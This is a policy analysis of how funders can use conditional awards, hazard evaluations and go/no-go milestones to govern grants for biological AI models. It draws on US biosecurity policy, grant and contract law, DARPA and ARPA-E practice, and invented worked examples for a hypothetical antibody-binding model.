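# Conditional awards and milestone re-review for grants that fund biological AI models

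## Grants for biological models and what a funder can know in advance

A biological model is an AI model trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict or design biological properties. Government agencies and foundations pay university laboratories to build these models, often in the hope of better vaccines and drugs. Some of the models could also help someone deliberately cause an outbreak. Funders have to decide whether to pay for a model before it exists, when nobody can measure its capabilities.

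A conditional award postpones part of the funding decision. The funder makes the award now but allows some later step only if the grantee meets a stated condition, such as testing the finished model for dangerous capabilities before giving it to anyone. Re-review is a second assessment of a funded project, once there are results or a model to examine. Whether such terms are worth the trouble depends on how these models are developed and how much a reviewer can tell from a proposal.

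### From proposal to release

In RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra describes biological tools as producing DNA and RNA sequences instead of text. That description fits models that design things, but others start from a sequence and predict something about it. The National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025), a workshop proceedings chapter, gives examples of both from Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology: RFdiffusion generates new protein structures, ProteinMPNN picks amino acids to suit a desired structure, and RoseTTAFold predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence.

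All of this output is hypothetical until someone makes and tests it in a laboratory, and Stuart thought that the need for this filtering and testing probably limits the risk for now. But getting from a computer design to a laboratory result is not always hard. The RAND podcast opens with an experiment in which scientists used trained AI models to design entirely new viruses that infect bacteria, not people.

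Once a funder accepts a project's proposal, the team gathers sequences and laboratory measurements, cleans them and decides what to leave out. The team then trains the model using software that repeatedly runs the data through it, compares its predictions with the known answers and adjusts its internal numbers to shrink the error. The final numbers are called the weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and train it further.

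The team then tests the model by checking its predictions against data it held back, which measures whether the model does the job described in the proposal. Finding out whether the model could help someone do serious harm requires separate tests.

Alex John London, a co-chair of the National Academies workshop, listed preprints, code repositories, data portals and API access, which lets outsiders query a model that stays on its developer's computers, as forms of release. A laboratory that promises open weights is following the field's custom of openness. Feilim Mac Gabhann, of Johns Hopkins University and the journal *PLOS Computational Biology*, said that 98 percent of published studies come with code, and Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory noted that most journals require researchers to release their models or code with their results.

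A laboratory that releases a model's weights cannot take them back. The weights are a computer file, and anyone who downloads it can run the model on their own machines without further contact with the laboratory. If the laboratory deletes the file from its website, people who already have it can keep it and post it elsewhere. A licence that forbids misuse restrains only people who choose to comply with it. Holders can also train the model further on their own data, which may add abilities that the original team left out or remove restrictions that it built in. If the laboratory instead provides access through an API, it can still refuse a user, look at the queries or switch the service off.

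Withholding data while publishing the weights offers limited protection. Stuart raised the idea at the workshop, and two objections came with it: the model becomes less useful for beneficial work such as countermeasures, and a determined actor could retrain it on different data.

### What a reviewer can read in a proposal

A hypothetical university laboratory asks for $3 million over three years to build a model that predicts how changes in a viral surface protein affect antibody binding. Many antibodies protect people by attaching to proteins on the outside of a virus. When those proteins change, antibodies from an earlier infection or vaccination may no longer attach, so vaccine designers want to know in advance which changes matter. The laboratory promises to publish the model's weights at the end.

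The proposal sets out the aims, the data, the intended size of the model and the team, and a careful reviewer can learn a good deal from these. From the aims alone, the reviewer can identify the kind of hazard to worry about before the work begins. For example, a model that ranks changes by how badly they weaken antibody binding gives a vaccine designer a list of changes to guard against, but someone who intended harm could use the same list to choose which changes to make.

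The training data put some limit on what the model can become. Stuart argued that AI tools for molecule design are powerful because the task is simple and the data abundant, while the data for something as complex as making a highly transmissible virus do not exist. By that reasoning, a model trained only on binding measurements for one family of proteins is unlikely to become a general tool for designing pathogens. The logic has held up, but it rests on a 2025 judgment about which data existed then. It also covers only the model as the laboratory trains it, not a version that someone later makes by training the published weights on other data.

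A reviewer can use the model's size to check the budget and get a rough hint of the project's ambition. The list of people and institutions shows whether the team can do the work and who abroad will take part.

How well a model will work matters most for judging its hazard, but a funder cannot learn this from the proposal. If the predictions turn out barely better than guesswork, open weights do little harm or good. If they are accurate, even for viruses absent from the training data, open weights could do much more of both. The proposal can state a target for accuracy on the intended task, but the model may not meet it, and the laboratory has no particular reason to set targets for other tasks.

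Plans also change. A team that proposed to train a model from scratch may find in its second year that adapting a larger published model gives better results, and the finished model then inherits abilities that nobody described to the funder.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told the workshop that it is hard to set a general threshold for when computational work becomes a concern, partly because nobody can reliably predict how a design will perform in the laboratory or how a malicious person might apply the research. That remains true after a model is finished. A second review in year three can replace guesses about the model's accuracy with measurements, but reviewers will still have to guess who will misuse it and how.

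### How much say each kind of award leaves the funder

US federal agencies pay for research mainly through procurement contracts, grants, cooperative agreements, and agreements known as "other transactions". The Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977 distinguishes the first three by their purpose and by how closely the agency expects to be involved. Congress has authorized other transactions in separate statutes for particular agencies.

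| Type of award | Purpose | Control during the work |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Supports someone else's project for a public purpose | Least: the agency chooses the project, sets terms at the start and reads progress reports |
| Cooperative agreement | Same as a grant | More: the agency expects substantial involvement, for example approving one stage before the next begins |
| Contract | Buys goods or services for the government's own use | Most: the agency specifies the product and can reject work that falls short |
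| Other transaction | Pays for research, prototypes or other work that the agency's statute allows | Negotiable: most of the standard contract and grant rules do not apply |

These are defaults. An agency can attach a strict term to a grant if it has the authority and the university agrees, and a contract can let the researchers publish whatever they like. The categories bind only federal agencies. Private foundations call nearly all their awards grants and can include any lawful term the grantee accepts.

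An agency has some power to stop even an ordinary grant. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US agency for biomedical research, has included a broad termination term in its awards since October 2025. According to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of rule changes for researchers, NIH may end an award, to the extent the law allows, if the award no longer serves program goals or agency priorities. But ending the payments does not prevent a laboratory from posting model weights it already has.

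The hypothetical award is a grant. Of the four types of award, a grant gives the funder the least say after signing, so any condition on the model has to be in the original terms.

### What US policy requires at the proposal stage

Federal biosecurity policy leaves this judgment to the funder. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) set up federal and institutional review for certain research with dangerous biological agents and toxins, but its section on "in silico" (computer-based) models was voluntary guidance.

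One of that policy's guiding principles is close to the case for re-review and would have suited AI models rather well. The drafters reasoned that life sciences research can produce unanticipated results, so someone must evaluate both the experiment and the information it generates throughout the project. However, the mandatory oversight covered only work with agents and toxins, and it did not last. The policy took effect on May 6, 2025, and that same month an executive order directed the White House science office to revise or replace it.

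The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated July 20, 2026. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which means work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways, such as weakening the protection that an immunization gives. Before submitting any life sciences proposal, the lead researcher must decide whether the work meets that definition and attest to the answer in writing. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when researchers use software to design new forms of biological agents, unless the research involves an "entity of concern," meaning a country of concern, or an institution or individual of concern working outside the United States.

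The laboratory in the hypothetical grant could therefore truthfully attest that its project is not gain-of-function research, because it will not create or modify any agent. If it also proposed to build viruses carrying the changes its model identified, the policy would apply, and the funder would have to refuse the work or send it to an independent review body. A foreign partner on the government's list of entities of concern would be a problem even if no one handled a virus.

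A model that the policy does not prohibit has not necessarily been examined and found safe. The policy does not require reviewers to ask what a purely computational model might do. Researchers must keep evaluating their projects and halt if the work comes to meet the definition, but the definition concerns research with a biological agent, so an alarming test result from a model would not by itself require them to halt. The policy does not stop an agency from adding its own terms to an award for a model. Its only provision on AI is for an interagency group, which the White House science office will convene to monitor developments at the intersection of AI and biology.

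Guidance for research institutions and the list of entities of concern were due within 120 days, by November 17, 2026. Each department's own guidance, including changes to its review processes and award terms, is due within 180 days, by January 16, 2027. NIH committed to meeting the 120-day limit in its July 28 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Harvard Medical School still had the policy on its watchlist of future changes, with the NIH requirements pending, when it added an entry dated November 16. That was a day before the deadline, so it doesn't show that NIH missed it.

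The computational exemption had not changed by then either. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), which the service updated on November 16, restates it in the July terms. A change that matters to grants for models is more likely to come in the January guidance, because that guidance deals with award terms. However, the guidance has to be consistent with the policy, so it could not impose a general ban on computational work.

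On November 5 the White House released a policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and related molecules. It requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. The Congressional Research Service points out that these duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on model developers. Screening takes place between designing a sequence on a computer and obtaining a physical sample, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology has warned that current tools could fail to detect new sequences designed with AI.

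### The funder's three choices

The decision on the invented grant thus stays with the funder, which can refuse, fund outright or fund with conditions.

Refusing a grant has drawbacks that are easy to overlook because they affect people who are not involved in the decision. Gronvall attributed gaps in scientists' knowledge of H5N1 influenza, which is now spreading in birds and cows, partly to the difficulty of doing research on the virus. She also warned that stopping work in the United States does not stop it elsewhere. A laboratory that one funder turns away may find another that requires no safeguards.

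Funding a project outright makes sense when reviewers are fairly confident that even the most capable model it could plausibly produce would add little danger. They may well be right about a narrow model trained on data that are already public. With the hypothetical grant, however, they would have to guess an accuracy figure that nobody will have until the third year, and they could not correct a mistake once the weights were openly released as promised.

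A conditional award lets the funder support the laboratory now and postpone the part of the judgment it cannot yet make. The National Academies workshop discussed a simple "if-then" rule, under which experts would review a model before publication if it turned out to enable the design of a novel pathogen with high fidelity. A rule for the invented grant would need a threshold suited to antibody binding and a person with the authority to apply it. It would also have to be in the agreement before the funder signs, because the current proposal promises to release the weights to everyone.

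## What makes an award conditional, and when deferring judgment pays

An award is conditional when a later step depends on an event that, at signing, may or may not happen. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, defines a condition as an event "not certain to occur" that must occur before a party owes its side of the bargain. Open Casebook's *Breach*, a chapter of an online law textbook, reprints this definition with the drafters' comments, which explain that the passage of time alone is not a condition. In the invented antibody grant, letting the laboratory post its weights in month 36 would therefore only set a schedule, while letting it post them once the funder had accepted a hazard evaluation would set a condition.

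Grant paperwork uses the word more loosely. "Terms and conditions" usually covers everything in the agreement, down to the format of the annual report, so the heading above a clause reveals little. The useful test is what happens if the event never occurs. (Courts have not settled how far a federal grant counts as a contract, so contract law is a guide here and not the last word.)

### Conditions, termination events and duties

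Trans-Lex's *Principle IV.6.10* (2020), part of an online collection of international commercial law, distinguishes a condition precedent, under which a right arises when a given event occurs, from a condition subsequent, under which the event ends an existing right. In a grant, a condition precedent delays a step until the laboratory has produced something, and a condition subsequent cuts off funding if something goes wrong.

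The difference matters most when neither the laboratory nor the funder acts. If the third-year money depends on an accepted hazard evaluation and the laboratory never sends one, the funder keeps the money. If the award instead ends when an evaluation finds a serious hazard, a laboratory that never runs the evaluation keeps its funding unless the funder notices the problem and acts on it. Requiring an accepted evaluation before payment is therefore much safer for hazards that only testing can reveal.

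The government-wide rules for US federal grants, published online in the eCFR, already let an agency withhold authority to start the next phase until it receives evidence of acceptable performance. They also make later budget periods subject to satisfactory performance and compliance with the award's terms. The eCFR's *§ 200.340 Termination* lets an agency end an award early for noncompliance, by agreement, or under the award's own termination provisions, which the agency must state "clearly and unambiguously."

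Those provisions can include the broad clause about agency priorities that NIH now puts in its awards, but a funder worried about a dangerous model should not rely on it. The National Law Review reported that on July 17, 2026, a federal court in Massachusetts ruled for a group of states that had challenged the administration's use of the clause to end grants already awarded. An appeal could change that ruling. A termination provision that names the event that triggers it, such as a failed hazard evaluation, at least avoids a dispute over what the agency's priorities were.

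A duty differs from both kinds of condition because it is a promise that the laboratory makes and can break. *Making Sure the Intended Conditions to Your Contractual Obligations are Actually Conditions*, a note from the law firm Weil, quotes the Utah Supreme Court as saying that failing to perform a covenant (a promised obligation) generally gives the other side remedies for breach, whereas if a condition does not occur, the other side has no duty to perform.

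The Restatement illustrates the difference between a condition and a promise with a shipping contract. A cargo owner agrees to pay freight on condition that the ship sails directly to Portsmouth, and the ship stops at another port on the way. The cargo owner need not pay, but the shipowner is not in breach unless he also promised to sail directly. Similarly, if an award only makes the last payment depend on a hazard evaluation, the laboratory could skip the evaluation, give up the payment and post the weights, and the funder might have no claim against it. The agreement therefore needs both a condition on the payment and a separate promise by the laboratory not to post the weights without an accepted evaluation.

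Some duties, such as keeping the weights secure or reporting unexpected capabilities, run throughout the project. The funder should state how long they last, because a recipient can end a federal award on its own by sending written notice, and a duty written to last only as long as the award might then end too.

A funder can lose the right to enforce a condition through its own conduct. According to the comments that Open Casebook reprints, a party may excuse a condition by accepting performance before the event has occurred, or by wrongly preventing the event. A program officer who releases the third-year money without waiting for the evaluation may therefore have given up the right to insist on it. A funder that appoints the only acceptable evaluator and then obstructs the evaluation may also lose that right.

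Advice has none of these effects. The 2024 federal guidance on computational models was advice, since a laboratory could ignore it without losing money or breaking a promise. An agreement can also contain advice, such as a sentence encouraging the laboratory to consider misuse before publication. US accounting standards help identify advice. FASB, which sets them, treats a contribution as conditional only if the recipient must overcome a barrier to be entitled to the money and the giver can otherwise take the money back or refuse to pay it. A barrier with no financial consequence fails that test, though it may still be a duty. A rule that the money may be spent only on antibody modelling also fails, because it restricts how the laboratory uses the money but doesn't make its right to the money uncertain. VSCPA, an accountants' society in Virginia, notes that many people confused restrictions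 with conditions before FASB revised its definition in 2018.

### What each of the four terms withholds

The four award terms that a funder might use for a biological model hold back different things.

| Term | What must happen first | What the funder withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Go/no-go milestone | The project meets criteria set in advance | Money for the next phase |
| Hazard evaluation | Someone tests the trained model and the funder accepts the result | Permission for the next step, such as giving outsiders access |
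| Release plan | The laboratory submits a plan and the funder accepts it | Permission to begin training or to share the model; following the plan is then a duty |
| Publication approval | The funder consents in writing | Publication of the weights |

A hazard evaluation becomes a condition only when the agreement ties a later step to its result. Otherwise, an agreement could require the laboratory to run the evaluation, file the report and publish the weights the same afternoon, whatever the report contained.

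Withholding money gives a funder strong leverage early in a project but little near the end. Suppose the funder pays the invented grant at a steady $1 million a year and the laboratory has a trained model to test in month 30. By then the funder has paid $2.5 million and can withhold only $500,000, and the laboratory already has the model, which was the expensive part. A term that withholds publication would still cover everything the funder is worried about, at least as written.

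Federal agencies can withhold the next phase of a grant or require "additional prior approvals," both of which the eCFR lists among the specific conditions an agency may impose. The listed grounds for imposing them concern the recipient's risk assessment, record of compliance, ability to meet performance goals and finances. None expressly mentions harm that someone else might do with the product. The risk assessment may take account of "risk associated with the program," which could plausibly cover misuse. But the agency must describe its risk criteria in the funding announcement, so one that considers biological hazard only after applications arrive has a weaker basis for imposing conditions.

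The agency must also tell the recipient why it is imposing a condition, what would remove it, how long the recipient has and how to request reconsideration. It must lift the condition promptly once the recipient satisfies it. These are good requirements for a hazard condition because they force the funder to decide what result would be acceptable.

The rules may soon change. The White House budget office proposed a rewrite on May 29 (Federal Register, 2026), but Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026) reports that Congress has barred the office from finalizing it through December 11, 2026.

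### The argument for deferral

The case for a conditional award rests on four premises, and it fails if any of them is badly wrong.

Deferring judgment helps when the hazard is uncertain at the time of the funder's decision and a better estimate could change that decision. If reviewers already know that a model will be harmless, a later test only adds cost. If they know that it will be dangerous, they can refuse the grant or insist on managed access, which lets vetted users work with the model without its weights being published.

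Deferring judgment also makes sense only if the hazard can be measured, at least roughly, once the model exists. If the tests were no better than chance, the funder would pay for an evaluation and learn nothing.

Release must also be irreversible, as it is for published weights, whereas a laboratory that withholds its weights can still publish them later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this asymmetry for natural areas that developers might destroy in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A society that preserves a valley can still develop it after learning more about its value, but it loses that choice if it floods the valley. Comparing average costs and benefits as they appear today therefore undervalues preservation, because it omits the value of being able to act on later information, which economists call quasi-option value. The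 Maxwell School at Syracuse University summarizes the result in a course reading list as a case for slower irreversible conversion when the land's future value is uncertain.

Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy would generally involve "some restriction of the activity," which is much weaker than a ban. Applying their reasoning to models takes some care, because a society can often learn about a valley's value without developing it, whereas a funder that refuses to pay for a model learns almost nothing about what the model would have done. That information comes from training the model. Their argument is therefore a reason to pay for the training and restrict the release. It would be a reason to refuse funding only if training itself were hard to undo, for example because thieves were likely to steal the weights.

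Finally, the funder must still be able to act when the information arrives. David Collingridge described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology's course but cannot foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, the technology is so widely used that changing it is slow and expensive. A single model can go through the same sequence within a week if a laboratory posts the weights a few days after training ends. A conditional award is meant to lengthen the period in which the funder knows something about the model and can still affect its release.

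### A worked example with invented numbers

The premises do not establish how good the test must be or how likely the hazard must be. The small calculation below shows how these quantities interact, using invented numbers and arbitrary units.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Benefit of open release | 100 |
| c | Cost of the project | 20 |
| p | Chance that the model is hazardous | 0.05 |
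| h | Harm if a hazardous model is openly released | 3,000 |
| f | Share of the benefit kept under managed access | 0.4 |
| e | Cost of the hazard evaluation | 5 |
| s | Share of hazardous models that the evaluation catches | 0.8 |
| t | Share of harmless models that the evaluation passes | 0.9 |

Refusing the grant is worth 0. Funding the model outright with open release is worth b − ph − c, or 100 − 150 − 20 = −70. Funding it but requiring managed access from the start is worth fb − c, or 40 − 20 = 20.

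Under the conditional award, a model that passes the evaluation goes out openly and a model that fails goes to managed access. The value is

(1−p)tb + p(1−s)(b−h) + [ps + (1−p)(1−t)]fb − c − e

The first term covers harmless models that pass, which make up 85.5 percent of cases and contribute 85.5 units. The second covers hazardous models that the evaluation misses, which make up 1 percent of cases but subtract 29 units. The third covers every model that fails, rightly or wrongly, which together make up 13.5 percent of cases and contribute 5.4 units. After subtracting the 25 units of cost, the conditional award is worth 36.9 units, the most of the four options.

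The evaluation is worth its cost because a pass changes the funder's better choice from managed access to open release. Once the model exists, open release is better only if the chance of hazard is below 2 percent. That chance is 5 percent before the evaluation and about 1.2 percent after a pass. Failing is less informative than it sounds, since about seven in ten models that fail are harmless.

The result depends heavily on s, the share of hazardous models that the evaluation catches. If s is below about 69 percent, the conditional award is worth less than managed access from the start. If it is below about 55 percent, the award is also worth less than refusing the grant. A funder that doesn't know whether real tests reach these thresholds has no basis for assuming that "fund and test" is the cautious choice.

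Changing one input at a time shows where the conditional award stops being the best option:

| Input changed | Conditional award loses when | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous models caught (s) | below about 0.69 | Managed access from the start |
| Harmless models passed (t) | below about 0.60 | Managed access from the start |
| Chance of hazard (p) | below about 0.005 | Outright funding |
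| Chance of hazard (p) | above about 0.076 | Managed access from the start |
| Harm (h) | below about 330 | Outright funding |
| Harm (h) | above about 4,690 | Managed access from the start |
| Benefit kept under managed access (f) | above about 0.60 | Managed access from the start |
| Evaluation cost (e) | above about 21.9 | Managed access from the start |

The upper limit on harm is the most troubling of these, because it means that testing before release is not enough to guard against the worst outcomes. An imperfect test lets some hazardous models through, and when the harm is large enough, those few misses outweigh all the benefits of open release. A funder that fears a catastrophe should probably require managed access regardless of the test result, or demand a much better test.

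The limit on f matters for more ordinary grants. If most of the people who would benefit from the antibody model are vaccine designers who could use it through vetted accounts, managed access might keep well over 60 percent of the benefit, and the funder could skip the gate.

The calculation assumes that the laboratory never posts a model that failed. It also assumes that managed access causes no harm, which favors both options that use it, especially managed access from the start. If a tenth of the harm still occurred under managed access, the value of managed access from the start would fall from 20 to 5, and the value of the conditional award from 36.9 to 24.9. Valuing refusal at zero is also questionable, because another funder might pay for the same model and attach no conditions.

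## Go/no-go milestones in defense and other research agencies

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, pays for many projects in stages and uses go/no-go milestones to decide whether to continue. This makes it a natural starting point for other funders who want to use such milestones. DARPA uses them to find out whether a technology works, but a funder of biological AI models also has to consider whether a model is capable enough to cause harm.

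### How DARPA stages a program

In its guide for staff who write solicitations, DARPA (2023) asks them to state a program's technical goals, metrics and thresholds in the opening section. Staff then judge proposals on scientific and technical merit, relevance to DARPA's mission, and cost. The program manager may add other criteria, and so could include biological hazard at this stage.

Funded work often comes in phases. DARPA's *Program Announcement for Disruptioneering* (2025), which covers a series of short exploratory projects, requires applicants to describe every phase in their first proposal. DARPA can then award Phase 1 alone and keep Phase 2 as an option, "contingent on the outcome of the Phase 1 effort and availability of funds." Nuckols (2025), in *DARPA Contracting*, a briefing from the agency's contracts office, notes that DARPA usually exercises options unilaterally, without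 needing the research team's further agreement.

Within a phase, payment can depend on milestones. DARPA's *Other Transaction for Prototypes*, a sample agreement updated in June 2024, includes a blank schedule with columns for the task, month, milestone, payment and "exit criteria" (the results the team must show). Each milestone has to be a measurable event, such as completing a test plan or part of the prototype, and not a status report.

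| Step | Wording in the sample agreement | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | "The Performer shall be paid a fixed amount for each milestone accomplished" | A team that misses a milestone does not receive that payment |
| Review | A DARPA representative is "responsible for the review and verification of the milestones" | The team cannot certify its own success |
| Change | "The DARPA AO and the Performer shall approve any Agreement modification" | Neither side can rewrite a milestone alone |
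| Stopping | "The Government may terminate this Agreement by written notice to the Performer" | DARPA must consult the team first but does not have to prove any particular grounds |

DARPA's representative consults the program manager, then either accepts the milestone in writing or rejects it and explains what needs correcting. The agreements officer (AO), who handles changes and approvals for the agency, signs off on the payment. DARPA's earlier sample agreement for small businesses, *Other Transaction Agreement for Prototypes* (2023), lets the program manager verify a milestone directly, even though the program manager has the strongest interest in the program's success.

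Some of the sample agreement's terms would suit a biological model better than ordinary grant terms do. Unlike a grant recipient, a team under the agreement can only ask to leave, with 60 days' notice, and DARPA may refuse. Terms written to outlast the project also stay in force, and these could include a duty to keep the model's weights secure.

The payment rule is less helpful because each payment must reflect the actual cost of reaching its milestone. If a hazard evaluation costs $100,000, the funder has no basis for holding back $1 million until the laboratory completes it.

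The hypothetical antibody laboratory would probably not be offered a prototype agreement. Nuckols describes these agreements as most applicable to nontraditional defense contractors, and grants and cooperative agreements as most applicable to universities. A funder could still copy the schedule into a grant, since the federal grant rules also allow phase-by-phase approval.

### Milestones for academic biologists

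Other agencies have copied DARPA's approach. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues describe an "ARPA model" in which program directors design programs, select projects and actively manage them. ARPA-H, which Congress established in 2022, applies the model to health research and can use negotiable agreements much like DARPA's. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, also works in phases, but it usually hires separate teams to test what its research teams build. Separate testers would be valuable in a hazard evaluation because they would have less reason to hope for a particular result.

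The closest precedent for the invented grant is NIH's pair of linked cooperative agreements, known as UG3 and UH3. A research team applies once for both phases and agrees on milestones with NIH before the UG3 phase begins. Near the end of that phase, NIH staff check whether the team has met them. A team that has can move to the UH3 phase without competing again, although NIH also considers its priorities and available funds.

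University biologists apply for these awards knowing that they could lose the second phase if they miss a milestone. So the field is already familiar with go/no-go terms, at least for deciding whether the science is ready for more money. A term that decides whether they may publish their model is much more demanding.

Running milestone reviews can be harder than writing the milestone schedule. *Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* (2026) describes a US Department of Energy program that pays fusion companies by milestone. The department struggled to find enough expert reviewers without conflicts of interest, and milestone reviews and payments often took months instead of weeks. Sometimes neither the companies nor the reviewers knew how much detail a milestone report needed. By the time the department signed the agreements, many companies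 had finished or nearly finished many of their early milestones.

All of these problems could affect a grant for a biological model. The people best able to test an antibody model may be the laboratory's collaborators or competitors. A delay of several months would also be costly for a university team that pays its staff from the grant, and would add to the pressure on the funder to approve the model without careful review.

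### What ARPA-E's records show

Some of the most detailed evidence on how officials use milestones comes from ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's version of DARPA. According to ARPA-E's *GOPHURRS Technical Project Management Aspects* (2024), a briefing for new award recipients, each team submits a quarterly report assessing its own progress against its milestones. Agency staff then meet the team and give their own rating, which may differ from the team's. A green rating means the project is on track, yellow means it is behind but looks recoverable, and red means it will probably miss its final targets or is so far behind that recovery is difficult or unlikely.

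The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) drew on anonymized project records from the agency's first six years, which Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney had analysed in a working paper. Across all project quarters, staff rated 55 percent green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red. Ratings tended to persist from one quarter to the next:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
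|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

All but three of the projects that ARPA-E terminated were rated red in their last quarter. But about a third of red ratings were followed by a better one the next quarter, and some projects ran to full term despite several red quarters in a row. The agency had no rule that ended a project automatically. The committee thought this discretion could be useful, since a lead researcher's illness might stall good work for a few months.

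At least 45 percent of projects also had a milestone added or deleted. The share with any milestone change is probably higher, because the database did not flag changes to a milestone's target or due date. When a team missed a milestone that had been too ambitious, the program director usually discussed changing the target, moving the deadline or dropping the milestone.

In *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found that ARPA-E staff frequently modified projects, especially their timelines, and that these changes depended more on poor performance than on strong performance. Projects with a shortened timeline or a reduced budget were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects of similar final size. Goldstein and Kearney interpreted their evidence as support for funders accepting high risks at the start and then managing projects actively.

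It is unclear from the records whether ARPA-E stopped the right projects. Staff tended to cut projects that were already struggling, and these might have produced little even with more time. The National Academies committee said it could report correlations but not causes, because the data lacked a control group and a systematic record of why milestones changed.

The data show officials using milestones to make real decisions, which is encouraging for conditional awards in general. They are less encouraging for hazard gates, because ARPA-E staff responded most when projects did badly, and a dangerous biological model could easily come from a project that is doing well.

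### When the threat of stopping makes researchers timid

Milestones can also discourage the ambitious research that a funder wants. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) analyses this problem with a model of someone who works for two periods and can use either a familiar method, with a known chance of success, or a new one. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but an early success would show that it is better than the familiar one.

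Some invented numbers make the logic easier to follow. Suppose that the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at first, and an 80 percent chance in the second period if it succeeded in the first. A researcher who uses the familiar method twice can expect one success. A researcher who tries the new method, and goes back to the familiar one if it fails, can expect

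0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02 successes

The new method comes out slightly ahead because the first attempt provides information that the researcher can use in the second.

Now suppose the funder ends the project after any failure in the first period. The familiar method yields 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 expected successes, and the new one yields 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.72. The researcher now does better with the familiar method.

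Manso's full model also includes the cost of effort and the temptation to shirk. He concludes that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure, and rewards long-term success. In his model, the threat of losing funding discourages shirking but also pushes people toward conventional methods, and either effect can dominate.

Some evidence for this comes from biology. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared investigators funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder that tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists funded by NIH. The NIH scientists faced short review cycles, predefined deliverables and renewal policies unforgiving of failure. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled the HHMI group and compared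 how each group's output changed over time. They found that the HHMI investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and changed direction in ways that suggested they were exploring new lines of research.

The science blog Nintil suggests that the effect may be too large to be true. It also notes that HHMI funds a narrow elite and that Azoulay himself was unsure how well the approach would scale. HHMI differs from NIH in several ways, including longer funding and more freedom to choose projects, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of predefined deliverables.

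I don't read any of this as an argument against hazard gates, because a funder can tolerate failed experiments without tolerating the release of a dangerous model.

If a funder withholds a laboratory's last payment at a go/no-go gate because of a bad result, the team has a reason to avoid the more ambitious version of the model, or to test it half-heartedly. The funder can weaken that incentive by paying for the completed evaluation whatever the result, and using the result only to decide how the laboratory may share the model.

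### Why a good program manager may be a poor judge of hazard

Funders use technical gates to stop projects that work badly, but a hazard gate requires them to stop, or at least redirect, some projects that work well. This conflicts with a good program manager's habit of pushing successful projects further. At ARPA-E, program directors must recommend ending projects that "fail to meet expectations," as the National Academies put it, and they may make later milestones more ambitious when a team meets its early ones easily.

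In the antibody project, an obvious harder target would be accuracy on viruses absent from the training data, but that accuracy would also make open weights more dangerous. A manager who had spent years building the program would have little to gain from announcing that its best model must stay private. The funder should therefore have someone independent of the program make the hazard decision.

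It should also put the decision in writing early. Seventy percent of the ARPA-E projects in the National Academies' analysis changed program director at least once. The committee found no evidence that this harmed the projects, but a new director might know nothing about an informal understanding that the laboratory would hold back a worrying model.

Little public evidence shows DARPA attaching hazard conditions to biological research. When it named the research teams for its Safe Genes program in 2017, DARPA said that their work on controlling and reversing gene editing would not involve releasing organisms into the environment. That limit was fixed and did not depend on test results.

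The other case people cite is DEFUSE, a bat coronavirus project that the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance proposed to DARPA in 2018. According to a leaked review summary that the online group DRASTIC published in 2021, the reviewers objected that the proposal did not assess its dual-use risks, meaning the risks that someone could use the research to do harm. They recommended that the contract include a plan for managing those risks if DARPA funded the work. DARPA did not fund it, so the agency never had to write or enforce that term.

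### Two milestones for the invented grant

The milestones below follow the format of DARPA's schedule, but their thresholds and payments are invented. Both milestones use rank correlation, which measures how well the model ranks changes from those that weaken antibody binding most to those that weaken it least. A score of 1 is a perfect ordering, and 0 is no better than chance.

| | Technical milestone | Hazard milestone |
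|---|---|---|
| Month | 30 | 33 |
| Task | Test the trained model on data held back from training | Have outsiders test the version that the laboratory wants to release |
| Criterion | Predicted binding strength within threefold of the measured value for 80 percent of changes, and rank correlation of at least 0.4 on unfamiliar viruses | Rank correlation below 0.6 on unfamiliar viruses |
| Who decides | Program manager | Someone outside the program |
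| Payment | $250,000 if the model meets the criterion | $100,000 for the completed test, whatever the result |
| If the model misses the criterion | The funder may change or end the project | The laboratory may not post the weights |

A finished model could then produce any of four outcomes:

| Binding strength | Rank correlation on unfamiliar viruses | Technical result | Hazard result |
|---|---|---|---|
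| Accurate | 0.5 | Pass | Pass |
| Accurate | 0.7 | Pass | Fail |
| Inaccurate | 0.2 | Fail | Pass |
| Inaccurate | 0.7 | Fail | Fail |

The second row shows the direct conflict. A score of 0.7 is the best scientific result in the table, but the laboratory could not publish the weights as planned. Managed access would preserve some of the benefit. A team approaching 0.6 would also have a reason to stop improving the model, or to submit a weaker version for testing and release a stronger one later. The term therefore has to cover the exact version the laboratory intends to release, and any further training should trigger another test.

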